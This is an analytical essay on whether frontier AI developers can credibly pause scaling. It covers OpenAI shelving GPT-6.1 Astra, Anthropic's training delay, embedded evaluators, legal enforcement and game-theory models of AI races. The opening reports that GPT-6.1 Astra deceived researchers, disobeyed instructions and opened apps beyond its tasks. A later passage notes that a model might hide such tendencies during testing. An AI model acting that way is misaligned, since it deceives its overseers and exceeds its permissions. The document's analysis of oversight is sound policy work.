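Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that on 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. Reuters reported that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. Drawing on the Wall Street Journal, Gangwar (2026) writes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that the model disobeyed instructions, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks. Moon (2026) notes in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* that the New York Times also attributed the cancellation to safety standards.

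The decision meant OpenAI gave up an October launch. Gangwar reports that the model was supposed to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help. But OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that September and two more GPT-6 models only the week before, so it already had new products to sell. It released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so customers probably waited a month or two for a better model.

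OpenAI's decision to withdraw the model is good evidence that a frontier developer will sometimes give up a launch because of what its own tests find. It is less clear how much concern about catastrophe influenced the decision. A model that deceives people and opens applications without permission is also a bad product and a legal risk, and OpenAI might have withdrawn it for those reasons alone.

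The case is a poor guide to how a condition on scaling would work. OpenAI's chief scientist had written that same month that the company would withhold further scaling as needed, but cancelling a release does not stop scaling. OpenAI evidently kept developing models, since it released a successor within two months. An interpretability condition might have delayed that successor too. The case also differs because the failures Gangwar lists were visible in the model's behaviour. If the model had concealed the same tendencies during testing, which is the kind of problem interpretability is supposed to help with, OpenAI might well have launched it.

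### Anthropic postpones a training run

Anthropic went further in November and delayed training as well as releases. It postponed pretraining its next generation of models from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. Amodei announced the delay on 30 November in his second essay on pacing. In the passage that StanislavKrym excerpted, he says that Anthropic had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time. Interpretability could contribute to the alignment part of that standard, but Amodei does not mention it in that passage.

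*Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better classifiers, the programs that detect attempts at misuse, which delayed some launches. In the preceding months it had moved dozens of technical staff from its core capability teams to alignment, security and safeguards, and it was now moving more than 100 others, including several leaders of its capability work. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research on improving future models.

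No accident or break-in prompted the delay, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), and Anthropic will extend it if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. Anthropic chose that standard and will judge whether it has met it. The passage announcing the delay contains no test that an outsider could apply. By the company's own account of what makes a pause credible, it should have said what would lift this one and who would decide. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) mentions that independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. If Anthropic let them, they could report in January on whether anything had improved.

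Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial", because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Investors don't seem to have been alarmed, since ABC News reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day. But the rise is a poor measure of what they thought of the delay, because other news may have moved a stock that had been trading for less than two weeks. If investors did expect the delay to cost Anthropic almost nothing, it is weak evidence that the company would accept one that cost a great deal.

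Some readers wondered whether the delay was real. Under StanislavKrym's post, the commenter Archimedes suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining a set of models and would have spent those weeks refining them anyway. Others replied that faking a pause would lose Anthropic trust for very little gain, and that an employee would probably expose it. The staff transfers are harder to explain as part of a normal development cycle. Moving a hundred people, some of them very senior, takes effort away from capabilities work for as long as they stay in their new jobs, which may matter more than a six-week pause.

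### What the critics wanted instead

The mathematician Olle Häggström thought the measures were hopelessly small. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he contrasts the 14-day wait with the 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposes as an initial legal requirement for everyone. The wait Anthropic was willing to accept alone is roughly a sixth to a quarter as long as the one it wants a law to impose. Häggström considers this indefensible. He argues that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that, whatever its competitors do.

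Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, criticises the theory behind Anthropic's approach. Amodei hopes for a "race to the top", in which other companies copy Anthropic's good practices to compete for staff and customers. He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice won them over, and that those companies almost always become more interested in it. Mowshowitz likes this tactic but thinks Anthropic also encourages its rivals to race towards superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, by racing there itself. He adds that a company doesn't have to lead to set an example. Amodei partly agrees, writing in a footnote that the race to the top still works, though less powerfully, for a company that is not leading. This weakens one of Anthropic's arguments against pausing, that it would lose influence if it fell behind.

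The best defence of Anthropic's position in this exchange came from RogerDearnaley, another commenter under StanislavKrym's post. If advanced AI has about an 80% chance of turning out well when Anthropic builds it quickly, but only 60% when someone less careful does, stopping alone is a bad bet. These numbers are his illustration, but they help to show where the disagreement lies, because they leave out any effect that stopping would have on other people. Suppose a lone stop might lead to a general slowdown, which would raise the chance of a good outcome to 95%. Stopping would then be the better choice if it had more than about a 57% chance of setting off that slowdown, since 60 plus 57% of the 35-point gain comes to 80.

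Häggström puts little weight on such calculations because he thinks the company should stop regardless. Karnofsky thinks a lone pause would backfire in today's politics. He expects it would make Anthropic look deluded and alarmist, encourage other developers, and make it easier for them to raise money and recruit. He argues that the leader of a race is the most credible party to propose a draw, so a company that stops may be less able to get everyone to slow down. But he doesn't rule out a unilateral pause in future, and has written a private document on when it might be right.

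Habryka wants Anthropic to stop scaling and campaign for a general pause, but he thinks stopping because of the old policy would have been the wrong way to do it, because it would have looked as though the company's own promise had forced it to stop and it now wanted to hold everyone else back. If he is right, a developer that stopped because it failed its own interpretability test might persuade fewer people than one that stopped because it found something alarming. The difference would be smaller if the alarming finding came from the test itself.

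### Whether rivals matched or exploited a pause

The clearest case of a rival going ahead is OpenAI's launch of ChatGPT. Amodei said at CFR that Anthropic had held back the first version of Claude for roughly six months just before that launch, partly because it was unsure of the model's safety and partly because it did not want to start a race, which began anyway. Anthropic arguably missed the chance to make the breakthrough itself, and Amodei thinks the delay had "real commercial consequences". OpenAI may not have known anything about Claude, so it probably wasn't deliberately exploiting Anthropic's caution, but the result for Anthropic was much the same.

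Karnofsky goes further and says that some companies not far behind the frontier would see any lone pause as an opportunity, but he declines to name them and gives no example of it happening. Google DeepMind was not slowing down in November 2026. Constantin reports that the day before Amodei's announcement, it credited a leap in its Gemini models to AI that helps to improve itself. Anthropic had not yet announced its delay, so DeepMind can't have been responding to it, and other developers have had very little time to react since.

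Evidence that any developer matched a rival's pause is just as scarce. RogerDearnaley points out that OpenAI had also lost about six weeks that autumn to its own safety problems. The two leading companies therefore slowed down at around the same time, so Anthropic would have lost less ground by delaying. But OpenAI attributed its decision to the model's failures, and Anthropic said it wanted to meet a higher standard, so the decisions look more separate than reciprocal.

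Rivals have copied Anthropic's written policies more readily. Amodei says that other companies followed the first scaling policy with their own within months. This is weak evidence that they would copy a pause, because a company gives up far less by writing a policy than by pausing, and both OpenAI and Google DeepMind later made some of their safeguards depend on what others did. After Anthropic dropped its pledge, Semafor noted that the heads of both Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no single company could slow down without help from regulators. If they believe that, neither can have much hope that the other would pause too.

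### What so few cases can show about longer waits

OpenAI and Anthropic have shown that a frontier developer can delay a launch or a training run by weeks without an agreement and remain at the frontier. This contradicts the occasional claim that competition makes any voluntary delay impossible. Karnofsky predicted in February that no frontier company would slow down significantly because of a policy like the old one. Anthropic's six-week delay doesn't clearly refute him, because the company was not acting under such a policy and people can disagree about whether the delay was significant. Mowshowitz promised in April to publicly admit he had been wrong about Anthropic if it ever paused for an extended period in a way that was "importantly costly". The six-week delay seems to fall short of that standard.

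The evidence is also biased, because most of it comes from the companies, which have good reason to publicise their sacrifices and little reason to mention the times somebody asked for a delay and was refused. Amodei writes that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or much of its lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz, who follows the company closely, says that it sometimes does the right thing when that hurts it and sometimes doesn't. Nobody outside the company can say how often each happens.

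There is almost no evidence about long delays. The longest in this record is the half year for which Anthropic held back the first Claude, when it had no product on the market and far less to lose. Anthropic's old pledge was the only promise here that might have required a pause of years, and the company dropped it before any pause was required. This suggests that a published policy is not enough to secure a pause that long, since the people who would lose by pausing can rewrite the policy first. It doesn't prove that such a pause is impossible.

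An interpretability condition would be more like that pledge than like the delay of November 2026, because scientific advances are harder to schedule than security work. Anthropic has already found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems, according to Constantin. Researchers trying to understand a model could reach January without knowing whether they needed another month or another five years. The company would then have to decide repeatedly whether to keep waiting as its rivals got closer.

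Anthropic's January review may provide a small test of this. If the company is satisfied and starts training, outsiders will learn little, because they don't know what standard it was trying to meet. They would learn much more if a competitor had released a better model in the meantime and Anthropic, still dissatisfied, extended the delay anyway.

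## Ways a single developer can bind itself

A company that promises to pause scaling gives up almost nothing until the pause is due. By then, perhaps with a rival about to overtake it, the company may prefer to keep scaling. Economists call this problem time inconsistency, which means that the plan that was best to announce is no longer the best one to follow. Outsiders can see this in advance, so they have reason to doubt the promise even if everyone who made it was sincere.

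A written policy does little by itself to bind a developer, as Anthropic's change of policy in February 2026 showed. A developer's promise to hold back scaling is credible only if someone outside its management can enforce it, breaking it would leave the developer worse off than keeping it, and the developer cannot get out of it by amending it.

A developer can also make a commitment that takes effect immediately. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz puts more hope in a company taking a stand now than in one saying it will take a stand later. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could promise minimum staffing or investment for its published safety goals. Outsiders could check within months whether it had kept such a promise. The promise would help interpretability research, but the developer could keep scaling without waiting for the results.

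### Staff and customers

Employees, candidates and customers who relied on a promise can punish the company for breaking it by resigning, joining a rival or taking their business elsewhere. But they cannot stop the company from amending the promise, and the amendment is lawful, so the only penalty is lost trust.

Anthropic's reputation has suffered this way more than once. Ruben Bloom, whom Mowshowitz quotes, says Anthropic employees told him in 2022 that the company was committed to not pushing the frontier of AI capabilities. When it pushed the frontier anyway, the scaling policy became the new reason to trust it, and then that policy changed too. Mowshowitz acknowledges that Anthropic may never have strictly promised to stay behind the frontier. Such ambiguity makes reputation a weaker way to enforce commitments, because people can't easily punish a company for breaking a promise if they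 disagree about whether it made one.

Staff can notice a breach more easily than outsiders can. Anthropic has an anonymous channel for reporting violations of its policy, and it shares unredacted Risk Reports with employees who have regular clearance, according to Williams and Freund. But many employees own shares and would lose money if a long pause let a competitor take the company's customers.

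Customers could get firmer rights by contract. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, advises companies that buy AI to negotiate notice of any material change in promised protections, a right to have problems fixed and, where feasible, a right to leave. A large customer could then leave if its supplier dropped an interpretability condition, but it might not want to if dropping the condition meant getting a better model sooner.

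### Boards and trusts

A company can give the power to enforce its promises to people who do not profit from breaking them. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes one example, the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, as an independent body of trustees with no financial interest in the company. The Trust can generally elect and remove a majority of the board. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) reports that this majority is four of seven directors. If management broke a promise to delay scaling, the trustees could install directors who would keep it.

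But the trustees do not have to do this, and few people could make them. Sharma explains that outside shareholders can enforce the trust agreement in court only if, alone or as a group, they have held at least 10% of a defined class of voting power for a year and keep it throughout the case. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, put Anthropic's expected valuation at $1.5 trillion. A tenth of the whole company would be worth $150 billion at that price, though the qualifying stake would be smaller because the calculation leaves out some shares. The trustees, the company and the founders can each enforce the agreement in their own right, but the company and the founders may be the ones who want to resume.

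The Trust's position is also less secure than its board majority suggests. Before the listing, Anthropic's charter gave other shareholders no way to override the Trust, and loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, inferred that any means of dismantling it must be in the trust agreement, which was then private. The founders now hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters other than the Trust's directors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. He also thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body, which matters if its members would have to decide whether researchers understood a model.

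Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, a legal form that requires directors to balance shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose. Experts told the Associated Press that this gives Anthropic wide leeway in deciding how to measure the benefit (ABC News, *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, 2026). Directors could therefore defend a pause against shareholders more easily, but they could probably also defend a decision to continue scaling. A stronger version would put the interpretability condition in the charter and require the trustees' consent to change it.

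The authority to pause is of little use if the company cannot afford to pause. Sharma recommends that before approving a launch, a board should have its finance chief work out how a 90-day delay would affect cash, customer obligations and pay. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, against $131 billion on hand. Some of those payments would still come due during a pause.

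### Evaluators inside the company

Nobody can enforce a promise to stop training without knowing whether training has stopped. Outside evaluators used to test mainly finished models, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that some of the worst risks may arise long before release, while a company is using a model internally. Testing just before release would also be too late to enforce an interpretability condition, since a developer could break the condition months before it had anything to release.

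In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators, outsiders who have access like an employee's and check whether the company follows its safety practices and commitments. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic says evaluators should hold no shares in the company they assess. The next month, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started. Six METR employees received equipment and desks. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto the publication of their conclusions, but *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that it can require them to redact some sensitive findings.

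A METR report that November assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, drawing on eleven weeks of work, about fifteen staff interviews and internal data. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). When a committee of the British Parliament asked about the redactions, Anthropic declined to provide the missing material. In its reply, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), the company accepted that this makes METR's work hard to verify and said that the information could help other developers go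 faster.

Secrecy is less of an obstacle if the evaluator only has to report whether the developer passed its test. The public could then act on the verdict without seeing the evidence, provided they trusted the evaluator. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, does not trust METR with this role. He objects that METR is understaffed, that it has close social ties to the companies, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. The last objection is the most serious because it also applies to an evaluator without social ties to the companies. Unlike a bank, which cannot dismiss its supervisor, Anthropic could end METR's access, though it would get bad publicity.

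OpenAI followed with a more limited arrangement, signing agreements with four outside groups on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but considers them well short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged. Apollo's team of six will work at OpenAI for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can say so.

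Embedded evaluators make it harder for a developer to break its commitment secretly, but none of them can halt a training run. In *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research itself warns that such work may achieve little if the findings have little influence on a company's decisions. The developer would have to tie the findings to a consequence, such as a board vote or a payment.

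### California's law on safety frameworks

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) gives some company promises legal force. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it. The framework must cover capability thresholds, safeguards and the use of outside assessors, but the developer chooses most of what it promises, so it could include or omit an interpretability condition.

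If a developer put the condition in its framework and then scaled anyway, only California's attorney general could sue for the penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. Legislators had reduced the maximum from $10 million, according to a California Assembly analysis. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, or about $1 million every eight minutes. The statute does not explain how to count violations, and a long breach might involve many of them, but it would take more than 5,000 maximum penalties to exceed a gain of $5 billion.

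The developer can also amend its framework first. It has 30 days to publish any material change with a justification, so it could drop the condition, resume training the next day and explain itself nearly a month later. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal duties, so the attorney general may not be able to enforce a promise that appears only in its Responsible Scaling Policy. They add that company frameworks also served as a foundation for New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act.

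SB 53 may do more to expose a breach than to punish it. If an employee responsible for handling critical safety risks has reasonable cause to believe that a developer has violated the law and tells the attorney general, the developer cannot retaliate. A large developer must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. Interpretability researchers who assess critical safety risks would probably qualify for protection, while those doing basic science might not.

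The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about compliance with a framework. This would cover a developer that pretended to have passed its own interpretability test. But it exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, and a company could often use that exemption while scientists still disagreed about what the test showed.

### Misleading consumers or investors

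American law more generally forbids companies from deceiving the public. The Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general can act on behalf of consumers, and shareholders can sue over losses that a misleading statement caused. But resuming scaling early is not necessarily deceptive. A company that meant its promise, later changed its mind and openly announced the change would be hard to sue. One that resumed in secret, or announced that it understood a model when its researchers had concluded otherwise, would face much greater legal risk.

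A stock market listing adds many potential plaintiffs, but shareholders seek compensation when the share price falls, and news that a company has resumed training might raise it. They are therefore more likely to complain about a pause the company concealed than about one it ended early.

Companies also word their statements to investors carefully. ABC News recalls that Google put its motto "Don't Be Evil" prominently in its 2004 prospectus, where it had no legal force. According to Sharma, Anthropic says in its filing that its assessments may lead it to delay or withhold a model, which does not commit it to doing so. Mowshowitz reads the filing to mean that Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators even if its rivals do not, but will otherwise slow down only if the industry does. A month later, Anthropic postponed a training run unilaterally. Investors could hardly have sued if it had gone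 ahead with the run, since it had never promised them a pause.

### A penalty agreed in advance

A developer could instead sign a contract to pay a large sum if it resumes scaling before passing its interpretability test. Suppose, using invented numbers, that resuming early is worth $5 billion to the developer and that evaluators would detect the breach with probability 0.8. The developer's expected loss is then 0.8 times the penalty, which exceeds $5 billion only if the penalty is more than $6.25 billion (5 ÷ 0.8). With a $6 billion penalty, the expected loss would be only $4.8 billion, so the developer would still expect to gain by resuming early.

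The required penalty depends heavily on how likely evaluators are to catch the breach. If they had less access and would catch it only half the time, the penalty would have to exceed $10 billion. If they would catch it only 20% of the time, the penalty would have to exceed $25 billion. The gain could also be much larger than $5 billion, which is less than a month of Anthropic's recent revenue, and it might grow as rivals got closer. A penalty that rose with the company's value would keep up with the gain better than a fixed one.

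A developer could back a promise to pause scaling by placing shares with an independent trustee, who would give them to charity if the developer broke the promise. Anthropic, at least, could stake a large sum this way. ABC News reports that it has pledged at least 5% of its stock to a public-benefit fund, and although that pledge is unrelated to pausing, 5% would be worth $75 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. A bare promise to pay might fail in court, because American judges often refuse to enforce a contractual sum that is meant as punishment and bears little relation to the other side's loss. Handing over the shares beforehand might reduce that problem, though lawyers would have to design the arrangement carefully.

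The developer could not lawfully amend such a contract without the other party's consent, so it should choose a party that would not consent easily. A supplier that wanted more business from the developer would be a poor choice. A charity that stood to receive the money would be keener to enforce the contract, but it would also be tempted to see breaches where there were none, so a third party should decide whether one had occurred.

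### Who decides that a model is understood

The developer usually judges whether it has met its own standard, so it can read an interpretability condition loosely enough that it never has to delay scaling, without formally dropping the condition. For example, if it promised to understand the "main mechanisms" behind a model's behaviour, it could decide that the mechanisms it had already found were the main ones.

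Even a numerical standard leaves a developer some room to judge itself favourably, as Anthropic's threshold for automated research shows. In August 2026, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, where it thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. A developer would have much more room to favour itself when describing how well it understood a model.

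A loose reading would also weaken the penalty. Suppose evaluators still notice with probability 0.8 that training has resumed, but an arbitrator would reject the developer's loose reading only half the time. The chance that the developer pays falls to 0.4, and the penalty must exceed $12.5 billion instead of $6.25 billion.

A developer can avoid triggering a capability threshold by not declaring that a model has reached it. An interpretability condition has the advantage that the developer must claim to understand its models before it can continue scaling, and an outsider can check that claim. Apollo Research proposes organising embedded evaluations similarly, with evaluators trying to verify or falsify a developer's safety claims.

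The embedded work closest to this so far is Goodfire's, though it serves another purpose. Goodfire, an interpretability company, is placing researchers inside OpenAI to study model internals during training. It will publish some findings, but its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. A developer that wanted a verdict on its interpretability work could let an evaluator plant hidden flaws in ten copies of a model and promise not to scale further until its interpretability team had found the flaws in at least nine. Passing would not prove that the team could find flaws that arose naturally, but the developer would find it much harder to dispute the score.

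### Promises that are too hard to change

In Mowshowitz's summary, Karnofsky argues against binding commitments because companies know too little in advance to choose them wisely. This worry applies especially to interpretability, because leading teams have already changed their goals. A developer bound to an abandoned goal might have to keep selling an old model when a new one would be safer.

But a developer that wants to escape a burdensome promise will also say that circumstances have changed, and may sincerely believe it. The AI researcher davidad, for example, thought voluntary slowdowns were a nice idea in 2024, when they might have led to a wider agreement, and by 2026 thought racing was right. He may be correct, but an outsider cannot easily tell a good reason for revising a promise from the change of mind that the promise was meant to guard against.

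A sensible compromise is to allow amendments but make them slow and give people outside management a say in them. Sharma wants any override to name the person responsible and record the reasons before a release, so that a chief executive cannot go ahead first and explain later. A developer could also require three months' notice before an amendment takes effect. It would then have to keep waiting for that long after deciding to give up, which would give staff, customers and legislators time to respond. Trustees could replace an obsolete test sooner if an outside evaluator agreed that the new one was at least as demanding.

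The promise can guarantee a pause only as long as the notice period. Three months is probably too short for a major advance in interpretability. A year would give researchers more time, but it could easily exceed the company's lead, and few developers would agree to a year's notice unless the pledge took effect only when their rivals had joined.

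## Game theory: when restraint survives rivalry

A developer's promise to wait only if its rivals wait can sometimes hold where an unconditional promise would fail. Economists have worked out when, using game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Their models of AI races leave out a great deal and mostly use invented numbers, so they don't work as forecasts, but they help show which assumptions an argument about lone restraint depends on.

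### A race in which nobody can react

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team receives a random level of capability, then chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. A winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 70% chance of building a working AI and a 30% chance of causing a disaster. Teams also dislike losing, and at the model's highest level of "enmity" they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

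The table gives the chance of disaster at that level of enmity, calculated from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas with capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 2.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

More teams raise the danger because a team's own carelessness matters only if it wins. With five teams, each is less likely to win, so it risks less by skipping precautions. Letting teams know how far along their rivals are also raises the danger, because each then takes only the precautions its lead allows. At this level of enmity, a leader that knows it is 0.3 ahead sets its safety at 0.3, and one that is barely ahead takes almost no precautions. Anthropic's current promise to hold back while it has a significant lead has a similar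 weakness, since it also depends on the size of the lead.

More teams, or more knowledge of rivals' capabilities, can sometimes make the race safer. Extra teams make it safer if each team knows only its own capability, and capability matters much more than the speed gained by carelessness. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is unlikely to win against many others. When enmity is low and capability matters little, it can also be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own.

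These teams choose only once, but a real developer that slows down can watch its rivals and speed up again, which makes cooperation much easier.

### Two firms that can change speed

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that each choose a speed of development at every moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). A firm's capability is the total of its past progress. Safety research raises a safety threshold at a fixed speed g, between 0 and 1.

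There is no danger while both firms are at or below the threshold. Once the more capable firm passes it, a disaster may happen at any moment and permanently end both firms' profits. The hazard may also grow as that firm moves further above the threshold. If a firm pauses above the threshold, the technology it has already built stays dangerous until safety research catches up.

Before a disaster, a firm earns profit at the rate e^(αA − βB), where A is its own capability and B is its rival's. Its own progress raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers that profit at rate β. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more if they advance together.

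Fudenberg and Koh concentrate on two strategies. A firm that follows the racing strategy always develops at speed 1. The pacing strategy depends on where the firms are:

- A firm that is behind races until it catches up.
- A firm that is ahead does whatever pays best against a racing follower. It may press on for a while, then pause until its rival or safety research catches up.
- Tied firms race while they are below the threshold and develop at speed g once they reach it. If they are slightly above it, they pause. If they are far above it, they race, because the wait would be too long.

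A pair of strategies is an equilibrium if neither firm could do better by changing only its own strategy.

### What pacing and racing are worth

Suppose both firms are exactly at the safety threshold and earn a profit of 1 a year. If both pace, each firm's profit grows at g(α − β) a year and no disaster can happen. With a discount rate of r for future profits, each firm's prospects are worth

1 / (r − g(α − β)).

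If both race, profit grows faster, at α − β, but a disaster may end it. A constant hazard λ has the same effect on value as extra discounting, so racing is worth

1 / (r + λ − (α − β)).

Pacing is worth at least as much when r − g(α − β) is no larger than r + λ − (α − β). The discount rate cancels, which leaves

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

The right-hand side is the profit growth that the firms give up by slowing down together. If g is 0.5 and α − β is 0.10, with time measured in years, this is 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.05, so pacing together beats racing together once the hazard reaches 5% a year.

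In this model, with a hazard just under 5% a year, racing has a nearly 40% chance of leading to disaster within ten years. Both firms would still prefer racing to pacing, because they would lose only their profits in a disaster. Fudenberg and Koh point out that firms that also cared about the harm to everyone else would pace more readily.

Above the 5% figure, both firms would be better off if both paced their scaling, but each might still race because it expects the other to. The figure is therefore not the full equilibrium condition.

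### Only racing, either, or only pacing

Take α = 0.30, β = 0.20, a discount rate of 15% and a hazard of 10% a year. If two tied firms had to fix their speeds forever, they would face these payoffs, measured in years of current profit, with Firm 1's first:

| | Firm 2 paces | Firm 2 races |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1 paces** | 10, 10 | 3.3, 20 |
| **Firm 1 races** | 20, 3.3 | 6.7, 6.7 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the one developers A and B faced when a catastrophe reduced each one's payoff by only 20. Both firms race, though each would be better off if both paced. But these firms can change their speeds. If Firm 2 can see Firm 1 speed up and will immediately do the same, racing gets Firm 1 a payoff of 6.7 rather than 20, so it does better by pacing and getting 10. Firm 2's threat is believable because once Firm 1 is racing, Firm 2 does better by racing too.

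This is the best argument for competitor clauses. At this hazard, if a firm promised to pace no matter what its rival did, the rival could race for a payoff of 20. Promising to pace only while the rival did would remove that temptation. But the argument supports only a clause triggered by what a rival has actually done, and Anthropic's version 2 footnote did not require that trigger.

For a constant hazard, Fudenberg and Koh find three regions:

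- **Below (1 − g)(α − β), or 5% here, only racing is stable.** A firm at the threshold can always get at least the joint racing payoff by racing, whatever its rival does, so it would not settle for pacing.
- **From there up to (1 − g)α, or 15% here, both strategies are equilibria.** Firms that expect restraint can sustain it, and firms that expect a race will have one.
- **Above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and perpetual racing is not.**

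The upper limit is higher because a firm loses more by slowing down alone. When both firms slow down, each grows less but is also harmed less by its rival's growth. If its rival races anyway, a firm that slows down doesn't get that benefit, so only a greater hazard can justify its restraint. If the hazard rises with distance above the threshold, the same limits apply to an "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would give racing the same value.

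The leaders of two frontier developers have described preferences that fit the middle region. Fudenberg and Koh's earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), recounts that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was asked in January 2026 whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too. He replied, "I think so." Amodei agreed, but said it was very hard to have an enforceable agreement. Neither man gave anything up by saying this, so their answers are weak evidence of how their companies would behave.

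The three-part pattern does not depend on Fudenberg and Koh's assumptions. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) analyses a simpler game in which players commit to always developing safely or always unsafely. Only unsafe play is stable when the maximum risk is below about 51%, both are stable up to about 92%, and only safe play is stable above that. These thresholds differ so much from the earlier 5% and 15% that nobody should treat either set as an estimate for real companies.

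### When it pays to pause alone

Above the upper limit, a firm with a lead can gain by slowing down even if its rival never does. In this model, the danger depends only on the more capable firm. If that firm stays at the safety threshold, nobody is at risk until the follower catches up.

Suppose the hazard in the example is 20% a year instead, and the leader is far enough ahead to hold back for a year without rivals catching up. If it holds back for that year and then races again, it gains about 0.18 years of current profit compared with racing throughout, because avoiding a year of risk is worth more than the part of its lead it loses. At a hazard of 10%, holding back for the year would cost it about 0.30 years of profit.

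Even when slowing down alone lowers a developer's payoff, the loss can be small. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples from the middle region, a leader slows down until its rival catches up, and then both race. The leader's payoff falls from 0.3448 to 0.3396, or about 1.5%. If the rival had been following the pacing strategy, both would have paced from then on and the leader would have gained. The value of slowing down alone therefore depends heavily on what the rival does after catching up.

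If the danger depends only on the most advanced model, a developer must be ahead for its pause to reduce that danger. When two firms are tied at the threshold and one pauses, the other advances the frontier and the danger is unchanged. If each developer's misaligned model is a separate source of danger, a pause by the leader would leave the follower's risk in place, but even a firm that was level or behind would remove some of the danger by pausing.

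Restraint is probably harder with more than two labs. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, finds that each lab races harder when there are more labs, and that one lab's restraint achieves much less than a common rule.

### Hidden models

The game so far assumes that each firm sees its rival's progress immediately, but real developers use models internally before they release them. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a fixed lag between building a model and deploying it. A firm that secretly races during the lag gets ahead, and its rival cannot close the gap by racing later, because both then move at the same speed. If g is 0.5 and the lag is a year, the firm that cheats gains a lead equal to six months of full-speed development.

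Pacing can survive only if the lag is short enough. With the same α, β, g and discount rate as before, Fudenberg and Koh's formula gives these limits:

| Hazard per year | Longest lag at which pacing is stable |
|---|---|
| 5.5% | About 6 months |
| 6% | About 1 year |
| 10% | Nearly 6 years |

Secrecy therefore matters most when pacing is only slightly better than racing. If both firms think the danger is well above the level at which pacing becomes the better choice, neither gains enough from a secret head start to make up for the race that follows. When the danger is above 15%, pacing is stable however long the lag.

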